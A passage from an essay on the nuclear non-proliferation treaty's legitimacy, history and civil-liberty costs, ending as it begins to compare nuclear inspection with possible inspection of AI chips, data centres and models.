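Ten years after the tests, India got much of what it wanted without joining the treaty. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to nuclear trade if India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under safeguards. American law and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, prohibited such trade. The group had formed largely in response to India's 1974 test. Its members had agreed that a country the treaty did not recognise as a nuclear power could buy reactors and fuel only if all its nuclear plants were under inspection. In September 2008 the group exempted India from this rule.

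ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more plants under inspection. India eventually opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. Critics pointed out that if India could buy foreign uranium for its power stations, it could save its own for bombs.

The deal with India was awkward for countries that had followed the rules. Brazil had to put every plant under safeguards to get access to the world's nuclear market, while India got access even though it kept its weapons and chose which plants to open. In Tannenwald's account, India's exemption suggested to many governments that the West objected more to certain countries having nuclear weapons than to the weapons themselves. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. It then blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material, citing the advantage India had gained.

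### Resistance from countries that keep the rules

In 2004 Brazil disagreed with international inspectors over panels that hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant. The Brazilian navy had developed the centrifuges, and the government said that foreigners who saw them might copy the design. Inspectors worried that an operator could rearrange the machines behind the panels to make bomb-grade uranium. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding the foreign origins of its design. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the pipes but not the machines. This was sensible because an operator who wants higher enrichment normally has to change how the gas flows between groups of centrifuges, and inspectors would see that change in the pipes. The plant opened in 2006.

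The danger was that other countries would ask for the same treatment. In 2004 the IAEA was trying to get Iran to open its centrifuge plants to inspectors, and Brazil's example made it harder to argue that a country hiding its machines must be doing something wrong.

Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any new obligations under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. At a preparatory meeting for a review conference, a Brazilian delegate urged members to avoid anything that would "further increase the imbalance" between the two classes of state. Brazil may also want fewer inspections because its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept Brazil and Argentina's inspections of each other as a substitute for the protocol when the two countries buy sensitive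 technology.

Egypt's objection concerns Israel, which has never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 and says it will accept no further obligations while Israel stays outside. It also refuses to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador quoted by Tannenwald, said that Egypt and its neighbours felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting because a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place.

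Egypt's refusal of the protocol has no direct effect on Israel, and it leaves its other neighbours knowing less about Egypt's nuclear activities. In 2005 the IAEA disclosed that Egypt had failed to report some past uranium experiments, though the Board did not treat this as non-compliance. Still, Egypt has little else to bargain with, because it renounced nuclear weapons before Israel made any concession.

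Even close American allies resent the rules. South Korea has long wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, as Japan does with Washington's consent. When talks on this stalled in 2013, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo called the chief American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment, while demanding that Iran enrich nothing.

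Scholars disagree about whether this resentment changes what governments do. Sceptics think governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds and use fairness as an excuse. In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), the German scholar Harald Müller argues that people care about justice for its own sake and that members will support the treaty only if they feel its duties are fairly balanced. Tannenwald thinks there is strong evidence that states without nuclear weapons refuse new duties because they see them as unfair. Her evidence is mainly what diplomats say, and governments' behaviour is more mixed. Most members have brought the protocol into force, including many that complain loudly about discrimination. Resentment seems to matter most where a government also has a neighbour it fears or a technology it wants to protect.

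### Four tests of legitimacy

A bargain can be unfair and still give its inspectors the right to be obeyed. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane separate the two questions. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that if people supported only fully just institutions they would support none, because they disagree about justice and need working institutions to make any progress towards it. They set lower standards, four of which bear on nuclear inspection. (They also require an institution not to persist in violating basic human rights.)

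The 191 states that have joined the NPT each consented through their own legal procedures. Buchanan and Keohane argue that this is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. Iran, for example, ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, whose subjects had little say in it, although the government that overthrew him has remained a member for more than forty years. Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, and suggest that states might have to reaffirm treaties periodically. Nearly every democracy belongs to the NPT, with India and Israel the main exceptions, but members no longer reaffirm it, and since 1995 a state has counted as consenting until it leaves.

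**Comparative benefit** means that an institution should provide something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide much better. NPT members seem considerably less likely to pursue the bomb, although nobody has isolated the effect of inspections. The obvious alternative is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, which bans the weapons for everyone. It has more than 70 parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so it cannot yet replace the NPT. The NPT therefore passes this test. It passes less convincingly for Egypt, because much of the benefit is neighbours' restraint, and Israel, the neighbour Egypt worries about most, is not a member.

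**Integrity** means that an institution does what it claims to do. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was more lenient with borrowers that had powerful patrons. The nuclear system has similar cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its own rule. When South Korea admitted in 2004 to secret laser enrichment, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find it in non-compliance. A year later it found Iran in non-compliance. The cases differed greatly, since South Korea had enriched a fraction of a gram and reported it, while Iran had hidden a whole programme for 18 years. But both had broken their safeguards agreements, and an Iranian diplomat could fairly ask whether being an American ally had helped South Korea. The inspectors themselves have a better record. In 2003 they correctly disputed American claims about Iraq's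 nuclear programme.

**Accountability.** The bargain most clearly fails this test. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires standards, information about whether someone has met them, and the ability to penalise those who haven't. A state without nuclear weapons has a detailed safeguards agreement, inspectors report on whether it complies, and the Board can send its case to the Security Council. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the standard is one sentence about negotiating disarmament in good faith. In 2000 they agreed to thirteen more specific steps towards disarmament, but at the 2005 conference the United States and others refused to acknowledge those steps. The five report on themselves when and how they like, and any of them can veto a penalty.

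Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to have enough information to challenge an institution. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, and whose buyer may reasonably assume the worst. An inspectorate that protects industrial secrets cannot fully meet this standard, and the IAEA keeps most of its findings on individual countries confidential. Inspected states can invite the same suspicion, as Brazil did by covering its centrifuges.

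They treat these standards as cumulative, so an institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim to obedience, and one that falls short on some may deserve reform rather than rejection. On that view, the IAEA has a good claim and the Non-Proliferation Treaty a more doubtful one. Tannenwald sets a stricter condition. She argues that members accepted an unequal treaty because the inequality was supposed to end, and that the end may be distant but "cannot be nonexistent". Her argument implies that the treaty would suffer more if the five nuclear-weapon states stopped even claiming that they intended to disarm than if they modestly increased their arsenals.

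### Does consent under pressure count?

Many members joined under pressure. The United States threatened its relationship with South Korea in 1975, and its diplomats campaigned hard for votes in 1995. Countries that stay out have trouble buying reactors. Buchanan and Keohane accept that consent must be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy. They doubt that a weak state's consent to join the World Trade Organization is voluntary enough, because staying out would do it so much harm. A critic could say the same about joining the NPT.

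Pressure doesn't always decide the matter. Let B be what a state gains from its neighbours' restraint, F the value of the freedom it gives up, and T the cost of the penalties it avoids by joining. The state joins if

B + T > F.

If B alone is greater than F, the state had good reason to join anyway, and the pressure only made it join sooner. If B is smaller than F, the state joined because of the pressure. Fiji must be in the first group, because it has no use for a bomb and would suffer in a nuclear war, so its F is close to zero. South Korea in 1975 more likely belongs in the second.

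The kind of pressure matters too. A supplier that refuses to sell reactors to a country that won't accept inspectors is withholding something the country had no right to demand, whereas an army that threatens to invade is threatening something the country does have a right to. International law draws roughly this line. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of developing countries wanted to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this could put almost any treaty in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Iraq's acceptance of inspectors in 1991 is a different case, because it rested on the Security Council's authority after a war and was hardly consent.

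The developing countries had a point, since a poor country that needs electricity may feel it has no real choice. But if economic pressure made consent invalid, most of the agreements that poor countries rely on would be invalid too. According to its abstract, *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if states did not agree to them in free and fair conditions. This supports the NPT, but it would also support any powerful country that wanted to force a useful rule on others. A safer view is that consent under pressure counts for less, so the treaty's legitimacy depends more on the other tests. Since the treaty does badly on accountability, the pressure on its weaker members can't be dismissed.

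### How the treaty became permanent

When the NPT was drafted, Italy and West Germany were among the states that did not want to commit themselves permanently. Article X therefore gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, with 175 of the treaty's 178 members attending, according to the Acronym Institute (1995), a British disarmament group. The five nuclear-weapon states and their allies wanted to make the treaty permanent. A small group of non-aligned states, including Indonesia, proposed renewing it for successive terms of 25 years. Supporters of a permanent treaty soon had more than the 90 votes they needed, but making it permanent over the objections of dozens of members would have weakened it. The dissenters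 could therefore ask for something in return for not forcing a vote.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the treaty's permanence to a stronger review process and a set of principles on disarmament. The Arab states, led by Egypt, made their agreement depend on progress over Israel. They got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which the Acronym Institute describes as a watered-down version of their own draft. On 11 May the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. Under the careful wording of the decision, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), the treaty continues because "a majority exists" for its indefinite extension, so no state had to say whether it belonged to that majority.

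The two sides described the agreement differently. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, called it an extension "without conditions", as quoted by the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute. Iran's ambassador, Sirous Nasseri, called it a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute. Legally, Graham was right, because the extension took effect under the treaty and cannot now be reversed, while the promises were only politically binding.

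Governments partly kept some of their promises. They had undertaken to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and they did. It is still not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons since it was finished. Governments have never seriously negotiated the promised treaty on ending production of bomb material. The Middle East conference, which members agreed in 2010 to hold in 2012, did not meet that year.

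### Why almost nobody leaves

A member needs to give only three months' notice to leave the NPT. Only North Korea has tried, though Iran is threatening to.

The treaty's easy exit probably helped it last, because a government that is unsure about a commitment is more likely to accept one it can leave. But a state that leaves has to name the extraordinary events that forced it out, and its rivals will conclude that it wants a bomb months or years before it has one. It also stands to lose its nuclear suppliers. South Korea gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors and imports its uranium, so leaving could cause power shortages that its leaders would have to explain to voters.

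Staying in is easy by comparison, even for a government that has doubts. The treaty lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, so a country like Japan can keep the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without breaking any rule. This makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, but less reassuring as protection against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Members have also been able to strengthen inspections without reopening the treaty. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board, and binds only the states that ratify it. Governments have never amended the treaty and have instead put new tools in separate documents, such as the Additional Protocol and the suppliers' export rules. States can accept these at different speeds, which has allowed the system to grow but has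 also left gaps in Brazil and Egypt.

Countries that have relied on the United States for protection have recently voiced these doubts more loudly. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew, and polls regularly find that around 70 per cent of South Koreans favour doing so. In March 2025 Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. That December an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government quickly restated its policy against them. None of these governments is publicly known to have started a weapons programme or moved to leave the treaty. So far Poland is mainly interested in being protected by French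 or American nuclear weapons.

Such talk isn't new. Tannenwald cites the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara, who complained in 2012 that countries without nuclear weapons have an "overwhelmingly weak" diplomatic voice. But the speakers now include a serving president and a serving prime minister, and their doubts are now about Washington. If alliances were a large part of why these countries stayed non-nuclear, the treaty could not keep them non-nuclear on its own.

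### Three failed reviews

The treaty's members meet every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to agree on one in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Earlier conferences had also failed, but never three in a row.

In 2015 the dispute was about the Middle East. Egypt and other Arab states wanted the UN secretary-general to call the long-delayed regional conference by March 2016, without waiting for Israel and its neighbours to agree on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada refused. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document, because it mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had seized that March.

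The 2026 conference failed over Iran, at least on the surface. The United States insisted on a line in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its plants, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so neither country had to block it in public. The United States said Iran had held the members hostage. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), another dispute might well have sunk the document if Iran had not, since Russia and South Korea disagreed about North Korea and nobody had settled the wording on Zaporizhzhia.

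The five quarrelled about almost everything else, but they worked together to weaken the text on their own disarmament. A call for urgent negotiations became one for "constructive dialogue". Earlier drafts had required the five to discuss their national reports in open sessions in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the final draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it into a "private plenary". The negotiators also dropped a line, noted by the United Nations, saying that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The weaker states thought they had received that assurance in 1995.

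It is unclear how much the lack of an agreed document matters. The treaty remains in force and inspectors keep working. Between October 2017 and June 2026, a period that includes two of the failures, at least 17 more states brought the Additional Protocol into force. Elbahtimy, who watched the final day in New York, calls this reasoning "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty draws its strength from political authority and from members' willingness to invest in it, and that three failures in a row wear these down. Inspections can continue for a long time while this happens. The reviews are the main occasion on which states without nuclear weapons can question the five nuclear-weapon states as a group, so repeated failure harms the states without weapons more than it harms the inspectors. Members have not agreed on a full outcome since 2010, and they will not hold the next review until 2031.

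### Did permanence cost the weaker states their leverage?

Singh thought the 1995 decision made the unequal system irreversible, and many disarmament campaigners have come to agree. The five no longer have to worry, as they did before 1995, that the treaty might lapse.

The argument assumes that the weaker states could have used that worry, but a country that voted to let the treaty lapse would have released its neighbours from their promises as well as itself. Egypt would have freed Iran and Libya, and Indonesia would have freed every other state in its region. The five knew that carrying out the threat would have hurt the states that made it. The deadline had not produced much disarmament before 1995 either. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect and nearly twice as many sixteen years later, and the large cuts came when the Cold War ended.

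A renewable treaty would also have carried a risk of lapsing that grew with time. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, the treaty would have had about a 66 per cent chance of surviving four of them (0.9⁴). A smaller risk would have protected the treaty better but frightened the five nuclear-weapon states less, so the weaker states could not have gained leverage over them without endangering the treaty.

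The weaker states kept some influence after the treaty became permanent in 1995. They secured the thirteen steps in 2000 and another plan of action in 2010, and they can still refuse new inspection duties, as Brazil does, or join the ban treaty. This influence has won promises from the five nuclear powers but has not been enough to make them keep those promises. The weaker states' mistake in 1995 was probably to accept political commitments in return for a legally binding and irreversible one. They could have held out for a fixed date for disarmament talks or for independent checks on the five powers' progress, but with only a few weeks and a minority of the votes, they might not have got either.

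If the treaty had been extended in successive 25-year terms, as Indonesia and others proposed, the second decision would have come due in 2020. The pandemic would probably have delayed it to the conference of August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Renewal would have needed only a majority, so the treaty would most likely have survived. But the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to seek those votes, and Egypt could have asked them what had become of the Middle East resolution.

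## Did nuclear controls also cost individuals their freedom?

The NPT binds governments and leaves each to decide how to treat its own citizens. An IAEA inspector has no authority over a journalist or a householder. But governments that feared the bomb passed secrecy laws, vetted workers and, in one case, bugged an engineer's home. In the 1970s several lawyers and scientists expected worse restrictions to follow.

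### Secret from the moment of creation

The American secrecy law is older than any international inspection. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category of information called "restricted data". It now covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, and using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified.

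Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out at home. The media lawyer James Goodale explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from a government file. It only had to show that the information met the definition of restricted data and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required.

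Officials used these powers early. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American, and the magazine burned 3,000 printed copies. In 1954, after a hearing into Oppenheimer's associations and his advice against the hydrogen bomb, the commission withdrew his security clearance. He had helped write the 1946 plan for international control.

### The hydrogen bomb article

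Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance, spent six months in 1978 and 1979 figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He visited weapons plants and interviewed staff with the Department of Energy's permission. The Progressive, a small left-wing monthly, had commissioned an article from him to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. Its editors sent the department a draft and asked it to check the technical details. The department offered to rewrite the sensitive parts, the editors refused, and the government sued.

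A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication of the article on 9 March 1979 and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that American courts presume such bans to be unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the design of a hydrogen bomb was comparable. He doubted that anyone could build the bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends.

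His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore by repealing laws or overthrowing dictators, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

In terms of the general trade, (p − q) × L > F, Warren was right that the loss L was enormous and irreversible. He was much less careful about p − q, the amount by which the ban lowered the chance of catastrophe. If a judge gives annihilation any weight at all, it outweighs any magazine article, so the same reasoning would also justify suppressing a good deal of ordinary physics. The case for the ban depended on how much time the article would save a foreign weapons programme. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information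 was hard to get. But the industrial difficulty he had described could explain it equally well.

The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that the three key ideas were already in public sources, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He kept the ban. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The article appeared in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of press freedom. Nobody has publicly shown that the article helped any country build a bomb.

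The Supreme Court has never decided whether information can be born secret. *The Conundrums of Atomic Secrecy*, a Physics Today review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on the subject, notes that the case left other questions open, including whether an outsider could have found a real secret so easily. In the 1990s the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, released a lot of nuclear information. Nobody could take it back, but her successors behaved more like her predecessors, according to Secrecy News (2021).

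The NPT is not to blame for most of this, because the secrecy law is 22 years older and protects information about American weapons. The treaty did play a small part in the Progressive case. The United States had promised in it not to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and government lawyers cited that promise as a reason to stop a writer from publishing.

### Fears of a plutonium economy

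In the 1970s many governments expected uranium to run short, so they planned to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and use it as new fuel. They also planned to build fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Lorries would have carried the separated plutonium between plants. Unlike used fuel, separated plutonium is safe enough to carry in a sealed container.

In *Policing Plutonium*, a comment in a Harvard law journal, Ayres (1975) asked what that would do to civil liberties. Accounting alone could not protect the material, because American rules tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent and an employee could gradually steal some without exceeding that margin. The government would therefore need to know whom it was employing. In 1974 Congress had authorised checks on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people handling bomb material. At a Kerr-McGee plant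 in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests in which they were asked whether they had joined the union, spoken to reporters or had an affair with a colleague. Those who refused were demoted to menial jobs.

Ayres expected the government to watch outsiders too. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission had called infiltration the most important kind of intelligence against groups that might steal bomb material. He found few legal obstacles to such surveillance. American courts allowed almost unlimited use of informers, and in 1971 judges had granted all 816 applications for wiretap warrants.

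Ayres thought that if someone stole plutonium, the police might search a whole city. They couldn't find a well-wrapped container from the street, so they would have to enter homes. He also discussed curfews, martial law and military trials. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* argues that even a short emergency could have lasting effects, because officials and courts would treat what the government had done as a precedent.

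Ayres wanted Congress to weigh these costs before it allowed plutonium recycling. Once recycling began, the danger would be real, and no judge would want to be responsible for a destroyed city. This is the strongest part of his argument, and Warren's ruling four years later fits it well.

In Britain the warning came from Brian Flowers, a physicist who had worked on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power and who chaired the official inquiry that produced the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976). In *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, extracts republished by an anti-nuclear group, Flowers (1976) wrote that an effective security service would have to infiltrate dangerous organisations, monitor nuclear workers and members of the public, and have powers to search and to clear whole areas. He worried about how large these security operations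 might become "within the next fifty years", and found it remarkable that he had seen no unease about this in any official document. In May 1977 the government promised, in a reply printed in Hansard (1977), to design security into nuclear plants, partly to reduce the need for measures that threatened civil liberties.

The journalist Robert Jungk went further in *The Nuclear State* (1977). He argued that a country dependent on such dangerous materials would permanently have to discipline its workers and watch its critics, and would drift towards authoritarian rule even if nobody wanted it.

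### The bugging of Klaus Traube

By then Jungk could point to the real case of Klaus Traube, who ran the West German company developing the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In 1975 Traube had met Hans-Joachim Klein through a lawyer friend. That December, Klein took part in an attack on oil ministers in Vienna. The domestic intelligence service suspected Traube of passing secrets to terrorists, and its agents illegally entered his house and hid microphones there. The service also told his employer of its suspicions, and he lost his job.

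Traube was a mechanical engineer, though Time magazine described him to American readers as a brilliant nuclear physicist with a sure knowledge of how to build an atom bomb. Investigators never found that he had passed anything on, and the authorities cleared him. Der Spiegel exposed the operation in 1977. According to the German weekly Jungle World, the interior minister, Werner Maihofer, had approved it. He resigned in 1978, partly because of the affair. Traube became one of the country's best-known opponents of nuclear power.

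The security service had some reason to look into Traube because of the people he had met. But fear of terrorists with plutonium seemed to excuse breaking into his home and ruining his career before anyone had evidence of a crime. No inspector or treaty required this, and Traube had not yet become a campaigner. He was the kind of trusted insider that Ayres thought governments would find hardest to leave alone.

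### Fifty years later

The fifty years Flowers had in mind ended in September 2026, and the prediction that most clearly came true was vetting. People who work in sensitive parts of American nuclear plants now go through background checks, psychological assessment and random drug tests. According to Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter writing in a law review, American rules already required barriers, alarms and surveillance at nuclear facilities, and deadly force when necessary. Britain has a separate armed police force for its civil nuclear sites.

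Surveillance of the public is harder to assess. In 1985 Cathy Massiter, a former British intelligence officer, revealed that her service had spied on leading members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, though it was looking for communists, not for people who might steal plutonium. In December 2005 U.S. News & World Report reported that federal teams had secretly checked more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington for radiation without warrants. Those checks are close to what Ayres described, though most of the surveillance introduced after the attacks of September 2001 would have happened even without a nuclear industry.

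No democracy has declared martial law or searched a city house by house to find stolen plutonium. The simplest explanation is that nobody is known to have stolen enough to make a bomb, so nobody knows what a government would do if someone did.

Another reason is that the plutonium economy mostly did not develop. President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977. President Reagan lifted the suspension, but uranium stayed cheap and companies had little reason to start again. West Germany finished the Kalkar breeder reactor but never fuelled it. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022.

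France is the exception. It separates roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and sends it across the country under armed guard to be made into fuel. It has restricted information about these convoys for national security reasons, and protesters have complained about that for years. But France has not become the state Jungk described. His prediction was therefore too strong even for a country that uses plutonium, although a few plants in one country are a much milder test than the hundreds of breeder reactors planners once imagined. The question may return, since the US Department of Energy began inviting companies in 2025 to apply for surplus weapons plutonium to use as reactor fuel.

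### Can a foreign inspector enter a private workshop?

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA request access to places that have never held nuclear material, including private firms. In the United States this raises a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and a treaty does not override it. Congress addressed this in a 2006 law that implemented the American version of the protocol.

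An American official first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the official can ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant. The application must describe what the inspectors want to see and how the agency chose the place. The government needs either specific evidence that something in the American declaration is wrong or missing, or a general plan that selects sites by neutral criteria. The judge normally hears only the government's side. For visits at two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows.

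The idea of a warrant based on a neutral plan comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 Supreme Court case about housing inspections in San Francisco. The court held that inspectors needed a warrant if a resident refused them entry, but that conditions in the area could justify one without evidence against that resident. Ayres feared that judges would use the decision to approve searches of whole neighbourhoods for plutonium. The decision's use in nuclear inspection has been much milder, because the warrant covers a named site for a stated purpose.

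This protects people less than a criminal warrant would, since a company can be chosen without having done anything suspicious, but it does stop officials from picking a business out of spite. Managed access also lets the owner protect unrelated secrets. If a judge refuses the warrant, the government has to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. The arrangement works for Americans because they have independent courts, which an Iraqi engineer in 2002 did not have.

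### Scientists as evidence

Inspectors can learn only so much about a hidden programme from buildings and dust, so they also need to talk to the people who worked on it. Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, gave them the right to privately interview anyone they chose. They could also take people abroad for questioning, along with their families.

The United States pressed the inspectors to use this power because it reasonably believed that nobody would speak freely in a police state. President Bush said in January 2003 that, according to intelligence sources, Saddam Hussein had ordered that scientists who cooperated be killed, along with their families. The fear was credible, even though American intelligence was wrong about much else in Iraq. Hussein Kamil, who had told inspectors about Iraq's weapons in 1995, was killed within days of returning home the next year.

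Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, was uneasy about taking scientists abroad for interviews and said he would not abduct anyone or run a defection agency. It was unclear how many relatives would have to leave before a scientist could feel safe, and a scientist who refused to go might look guilty. In January 2003 inspectors searched the Baghdad home of the physicist Faleh Hassan and took some 3,000 pages of documents. He said afterwards that an American inspector had offered to get him out of Iraq by arranging medical treatment for his wife, and that he had refused. No interview took place abroad before the war.

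These scientists were supposed to reveal weapons that Iraq no longer had. After the invasion, American forces held Rihab Taha and Huda Ammash, two women who had worked on Iraq's biological programme, until December 2005 and then released them without charge.

In Iran, the danger to nuclear scientists came from outside the country. In 2007 a UN Security Council resolution named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi in a public list of people whose assets states should freeze. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010 and died in Israel's strikes in June 2025. According to Iranian officials, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, two years after Israel's prime minister told a television audience to remember his name. Israel said it killed more than ten nuclear scientists in the 2025 war.

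Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists. No published evidence supports that, and Israel had its own sources, but the Security Council's list was public. An inspectorate can keep scientists' names out of its reports, but it can hardly avoid learning them, and the scientists have no way of checking who else will. Nuclear controls and the conflict around them have done a few dozen people far greater harm than an invasion of privacy, and nobody asked for their consent.

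### What if bombs had been easy to make?

Nearly everyone else lost little freedom. People in countries under inspection rarely notice it, mainly because a bomb requires material and equipment that few places have. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and roughly a thousand modern centrifuges running for a year. Inspectors can therefore watch the 1,300 or so relevant sites and leave everybody else alone.

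In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. He points out that before the 1940s physicists could not have known that a nuclear bomb would need rare material. He asks what would have happened if the world had been less lucky, and someone could have set one off by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

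Bostrom argues that ordinary law could not cope with this. Governments could not ban glass and metal, and the knowledge would spread. Police usually act after a crime, which would be too late to save a city. Almost nobody wants to cause mass destruction, but in a large population a few people always will. He concludes that such a world would survive only if governments could stop nearly anyone who tried. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones whose recordings computers would scan for signs of bomb-making. He does not recommend this for the world as it is, and he acknowledges that it could be badly abused.

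An invented calculation shows why he thinks the stakes could justify it. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that is about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If each killed 100,000 people, 800 million would die. Surveillance that stopped 99 per cent of the attempts would cut the deaths to 8 million.

On the same numbers, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would give the police 8 million false suspects, about a thousand for every real one. Traube lost his job because of one such mistake.

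Critics often object that surveillance could never be perfect. This objection is serious for something like an engineered virus, where one successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but weaker for bombs, since stopping most of them would save most of the victims.

A better objection is that surveillance on this scale could itself be a catastrophe. Warren could treat censorship as the lesser danger because people can always overthrow a dictator. A government that recorded every conversation might make that impossible, and then the loss of freedom would be as irreversible as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point about world government, which Bostrom thinks would be needed to prevent some dangers. When many governments make different choices, one can ruin itself while others survive, but a mistake by a single world government could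 ruin everyone.

Nobody knows whether a black ball exists. Bostrom's hypothesis is about what would happen if technology keeps developing, and he offers no measured probability. Supporters can fairly answer that physicists in 1935 had no such probability either. But a possibility nobody can estimate is poor grounds for a permanent restriction on everyone, especially when governments could instead make plans and act on them only if a particular danger appeared. Bostrom would reply that a system of restrictions takes years to build and a black ball might leave only weeks to respond.

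In 1975, Ayres had in effect described a halfway case, in which stolen plutonium would let small groups skip the hardest step in making a bomb. He predicted that this danger would lead to informers and house searches, and his remedy was to do without the plutonium. Bostrom also considers holding back dangerous technologies, but doubts that every country would do so. Plutonium was unusually easy to give up because producing it required large, expensive plants and it had a cheap substitute.

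Many other dangerous materials are more common than uranium but less common than window glass. Some fertilisers, for example, can be made into explosives, and the European Union restricts their sale to the public. Farmers can still buy them, and the authorities don't need to monitor farmers' conversations. Such controls remain tolerable as long as some necessary ingredient is unusual enough to track. It is unclear whether advanced AI has such an ingredient.

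## Could inspectors check AI as they check uranium?

Specialised computer chips are the best candidate for a rare ingredient in AI. To train a large model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and images through thousands of these chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. An inspector could examine the chips, the data centres that house them, the trained models or what the researchers know.

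| | Bomb material | AI chips | Data centres | Trained models | Research knowledge |
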